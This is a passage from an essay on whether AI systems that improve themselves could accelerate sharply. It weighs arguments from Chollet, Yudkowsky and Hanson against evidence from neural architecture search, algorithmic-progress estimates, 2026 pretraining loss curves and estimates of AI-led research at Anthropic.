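François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a broader case in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In a summary that Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet described the brain as one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture, and said the environment now limits human intelligence more than the brain does. He also argued that when one part of a self-improving system gets better, other parts become bottlenecks. His main example was science, which he thought had advanced at a roughly steady pace despite far more researchers and better tools.

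The philosopher David Thorstad questions the evidence that AI will rapidly improve itself in his paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary of the paper, many of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's examples describe what rapid self-improvement would look like without giving any reason to expect it.

### A designer that can plan ahead

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that evolution is a poor guide to what an intelligent designer can do. Natural selection favours a mutation only if it already helps the organism carrying it, whereas an engineer can plan an engine whose parts are useless until all are in place. In the earlier example of three settings that help only together, an engineer who understood why the network trained badly could work out all three values before trying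 any.

When Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008, Yudkowsky thought that an AI able to rewrite its own design might improve so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations by many organisations that trade with and copy one another, and he doubted that a few big insights would give one project a decisive lead. His doubts therefore did not depend on machines being unable to make large jumps.

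The debate did include a case of machine self-improvement, EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It could modify its own rules of thumb, including its rules for modifying rules. Yudkowsky acknowledged that it stalled because its improvements did not lead to enough further ones. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), he objected to Chollet's claim that intelligence is always specialised, arguing that human brains evolved for a narrow range of problems but still proved general enough to get people to the moon.

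The sceptical argument did not originally come from the record of NAS, though that record can be used to test it. Allen and Greaves wrote five years before Zoph and Le's paper, and the 2008 debate was earlier still. Chollet's essay appeared a year after that paper, but he argued from human intelligence and the history of science. Those who do bring up NAS tend to be building research agents. Karpathy called it useless compared with his own agent. Discovery Loop, a company whose four founders include Quoc Le, lists NAS among the founders' past achievements and plans to start by automating machine-learning research.

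### Whether early NAS is a fair comparison

Automated design consisted almost entirely of local steps until about 2023, but those searches were very unlikely to show anything else. The programs that proposed designs had no information about neural networks beyond the scores of earlier candidates, and the search spaces, such as NAS-Bench-101, were so easy that small steps were enough to find good designs. The results are good evidence about blind search, but Yudkowsky never claimed that blind search could make coordinated changes.

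Language models can reason about a design before testing it. The matrix multiplication algorithm with exponent 9/4 is a strong counterexample to the general claim that machines only make local changes. It is weaker evidence about designing AI systems, because no one can prove how well a new network will train.

When language models design networks, they have mostly stayed close to known designs. All 41 seed networks that Jeong and colleagues examined in AgentNAS belonged to familiar families. This could reflect a lack of ability, the lack of a good theory of training, or rules that make agents discard any change that doesn't help immediately. The rules explain part of it, because agents with looser objectives in the Arena study kept changes that autoresearch would have rejected. Reasoning effort also matters, since the share of AI4AI-Bench submissions that changed how a model learns rose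 to 64% at the highest effort. Both results would be surprising if machine designers had a fixed inability to go beyond tuning.

### Borrowed human ideas

Nearly every machine-made design relied on parts that people had invented. The Transformer's human designers also combined existing parts, including attention, skip connections, normalisation and feed-forward layers, and their boldest step was to leave out recurrence. If we dismiss a machine's design because every part has a precedent, we would have to dismiss much of the best human work too.

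People also adopt designs that machines have found. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants try to train a small language model to a set loss in the shortest time on eight GPUs. One technique they adopted was squared ReLU, which the Primer search had found.

Borrowing matters more for predicting how long progress can last. A model that has read the whole research literature can combine existing ideas in ways no person has thought of, but it will eventually run low on new combinations unless it adds ideas of its own. Experiments can provide these. In ASI-Arch, a language model traced 44.8% of the components in the best designs to the system's own earlier experiments. Those experiments mostly refined known mechanisms, so the figure does not show that the system could have kept making progress without new human ideas.

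### How much human progress came from large changes

If most human progress came from a few big redesigns, a machine limited to small changes would miss most of the gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much of the progress in language models came from such redesigns. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had cut the computation needed to reach a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

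In experiments that removed modern features from a small Transformer, such as its activation function, normalisation, position encoding and optimiser, most of these features saved less than a factor of two in compute. All the tested changes together, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, saved a factor of 7.9.

They then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. For each kind of network, the loss L fell with computation C roughly as

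L − L₀ = a · C^(−α),

where L₀ is the part of the loss that no model can remove. The exponent α was larger for Transformers. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs more computation than a Transformer by a factor proportional to

C^(α_T/α_L − 1),

where C is the Transformer's computation and α_T and α_L are the exponents for the Transformer and the LSTM. The advantage therefore keeps growing with scale. It was 7.9-fold at one level of quality and 29-fold at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the training budgets of 2023.

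| Change | Estimated saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Together | About 3,360-fold | 100% |

The shares are on a logarithmic scale because the savings multiply. The second row is about how developers divide computation between model size and training text. In a 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues favoured larger models, but the 2022 "Chinchilla" study by Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion.

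Two changes thus account for 88% of the reconstructed progress, but a large gain does not always need a non-local jump. The Chinchilla change adjusted the ratio of training data to model size. The Transformer introduced a new principle, but researchers reached it in stages. In 2014 they added attention to recurrent translation networks, which improved even with the recurrence still in place. In 2017 they removed the recurrence. Removing it first would have left those networks with no way to carry information between words.

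The 88% figure depends on a long extrapolation, from networks of at most 29 million weights to the 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations. Better-tuned LSTMs might scale better than the ones Gundlach and colleagues trained, but when they varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the two large changes still accounted for most of the progress. Their total is also a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000-fold estimate. They ran no experiments on training data, and their analysis stops at 2023, before most of the recent gains from reinforcement learning.

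Other estimates of the Transformer's contribution are lower. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to more than 200 published systems and put the Transformer's saving in computation at about a factor of seven, or 20% of the total saving on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues quote a factor of 60 from the same work, which would raise the share to about 41%. Ho and colleagues say their figure may be too low if the Transformer also made it easier to use more computation.

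Much progress since the Transformer has come from training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data saved a factor of 12.0 and newer model recipes a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so a researcher could have improved either one alone. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could find many such data improvements simply by testing them. They also caution that the main value of new model designs may have been to make much larger training runs possible, which small experiments don't measure.

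Scale is a problem for any automatic search. Gundlach and colleagues warn that an improvement whose advantage grows with model size can look modest in a small test, and that some algorithms might even hurt small models while helping large ones. A program that keeps only the designs that perform best after five minutes of training would discard such algorithms. Finding them takes large experiments, so a shortage of computing power could slow discovery however good the designer is.

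### How fast small steps can add up

Many small steps can produce a large gain. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement that averages about 4.6% per record. Some steps were much larger than average, and one introduced Muon, a new optimiser that developers later used for large models such as Kimi K2. Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person.

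The 22,000-fold estimate for 2012 to 2023 corresponds to a 2.83-fold gain each year. About 23 improvements of 4.6% a year would match that if their gains multiplied, but in practice improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got 21.7-fold when they multiplied the separate gains of the changes they had tested, but measured only 7.9-fold for all the changes together, which is a third less on a logarithmic scale.

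Successive improvements may also get smaller. Karpathy's agent found 20 changes in two days that together made training 11% faster, or about 0.5% each. That is fast, but there is no evidence that the agent could keep up that pace. In Safdar and Saadeldin's ten-week experiment, the first idea produced about 80% of the total gain.

Whether self-improvement speeds up depends on a race between these effects. Call the ability of AI systems A. Suppose research output grows in proportion to A^s, while the effort needed for the next doubling of ability grows in proportion to A^d. Each doubling then takes

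2^(d − s)

times as long as the one before. With s = 1 and d = 0.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and progress accelerates. With d = 1.5, each takes 41% longer. The complexity brake is a reason to think that d is above zero, but progress slows only if d is also greater than s. This holds for jumps and for small steps alike, so an AI limited to local steps could still accelerate if it made them fast enough and they did not shrink too quickly.

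NAS provides little evidence on whether an AI system that improves itself gets better at making further improvements, because finding better networks did not make its search programs better at searching. For example, the search that found AmoebaNet did not use the NASNet network to propose designs. Companies that use their latest models to develop the next ones can provide more relevant evidence.

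### The fall in pretraining loss in 2026

Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, before any later training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably begin as soon as 2027.

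In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, fitted two straight lines to the results for OpenAI's models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict instead that loss falls more slowly as it gets lower.

A loss curve shows that models improved, but not whether people, machines or extra computing power caused the improvement. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't require machine-made design. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and a company executive described its March 2026 model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, people solved the technical problems, applied their accumulated ideas and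 then used computing power that was already available.

The record fits that account well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The "seven times" figure therefore compares the recent fall with a period that included a long stall. The timing also makes machines less likely to be the main cause of the first drop. A large training run takes months, so developers must have settled much of the design in 2025. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own. By October they completed 46%, and OpenAI says its Codex agent has contributed to insights about pretraining. Machines may therefore have played a larger part in the later models.

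The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Mowshowitz relays, but doubts, the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Two indexes of overall ability show no matching break in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers.

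Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's reply to Pachocki. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had similar losses but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, largely because of reinforcement learning. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) estimates that, among models with public weights, ability at a fixed loss rises about half as fast as the best models improve overall. A machine could therefore contribute a great deal to AI progress without changing the loss curve.

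### Who is speeding up Anthropic's research

Anthropic published a more direct estimate in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate. The estimate doesn't measure how much each piece of work improved the models, so the work Claude led could account for far more or far less than a quarter of the progress. That work could also consist entirely of local steps.

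METR then examined Anthropic's research from the inside. Davidson's *Updates from METR report* (2026) summarises the result as a roughly twofold speed-up, which METR attributes mostly to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore cannot check what kinds of change Claude made.

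METR credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the true share is below half, using a model in which progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45.

In this formula, labour includes the work of AI agents. Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power for experiments also doubles, twice the labour is enough, and labour accounts for only 55% of the speed-up on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli expects Anthropic to have expanded its computing power because AI gave researchers more ideas to test. If so, AI partly caused that expansion too, so the two contributions are hard to separate.

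Another explanation, which gives AI-led research even less credit, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the first observation, finding that progress accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models on three of four measures.

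Davidson considers the evidence a moderate reason to expect self-improvement to accelerate. Progress at Anthropic roughly doubled without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the view that extra research labour hardly helps. A shortage of computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The evidence also does not show what would happen if training runs stopped growing and researchers lost the gains that appear only at larger scale.

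### Two current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks this evidence points to very rapid change. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, every contributor judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly every task before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. They rely mainly on an estimate of how much AI already speeds up one company's research. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by three of the group's members (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), also calls the acceleration in OpenAI's loss curve remarkable.

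Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan give a different reading in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they do not assume that it leads to superintelligence. They think how quickly people and organisations adapt will determine how fast AI changes society. They also see a widening gap between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their view is closer to Chollet's bottlenecks than to the complexity brake, because it does not depend on machines being limited to local steps.

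Designing AI systems falls between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. Every training run returns a score, so an agent can test thousands of small changes without human judgement. But cheap tests can mislead, and full-size runs cost too much to repeat for every idea. The AI Futures Project's forecast becomes more plausible if good results on small models reliably carry over to large ones. But if many of the important gains appear only at full scale, even a designer capable of large jumps will have to wait for computing power to test them.
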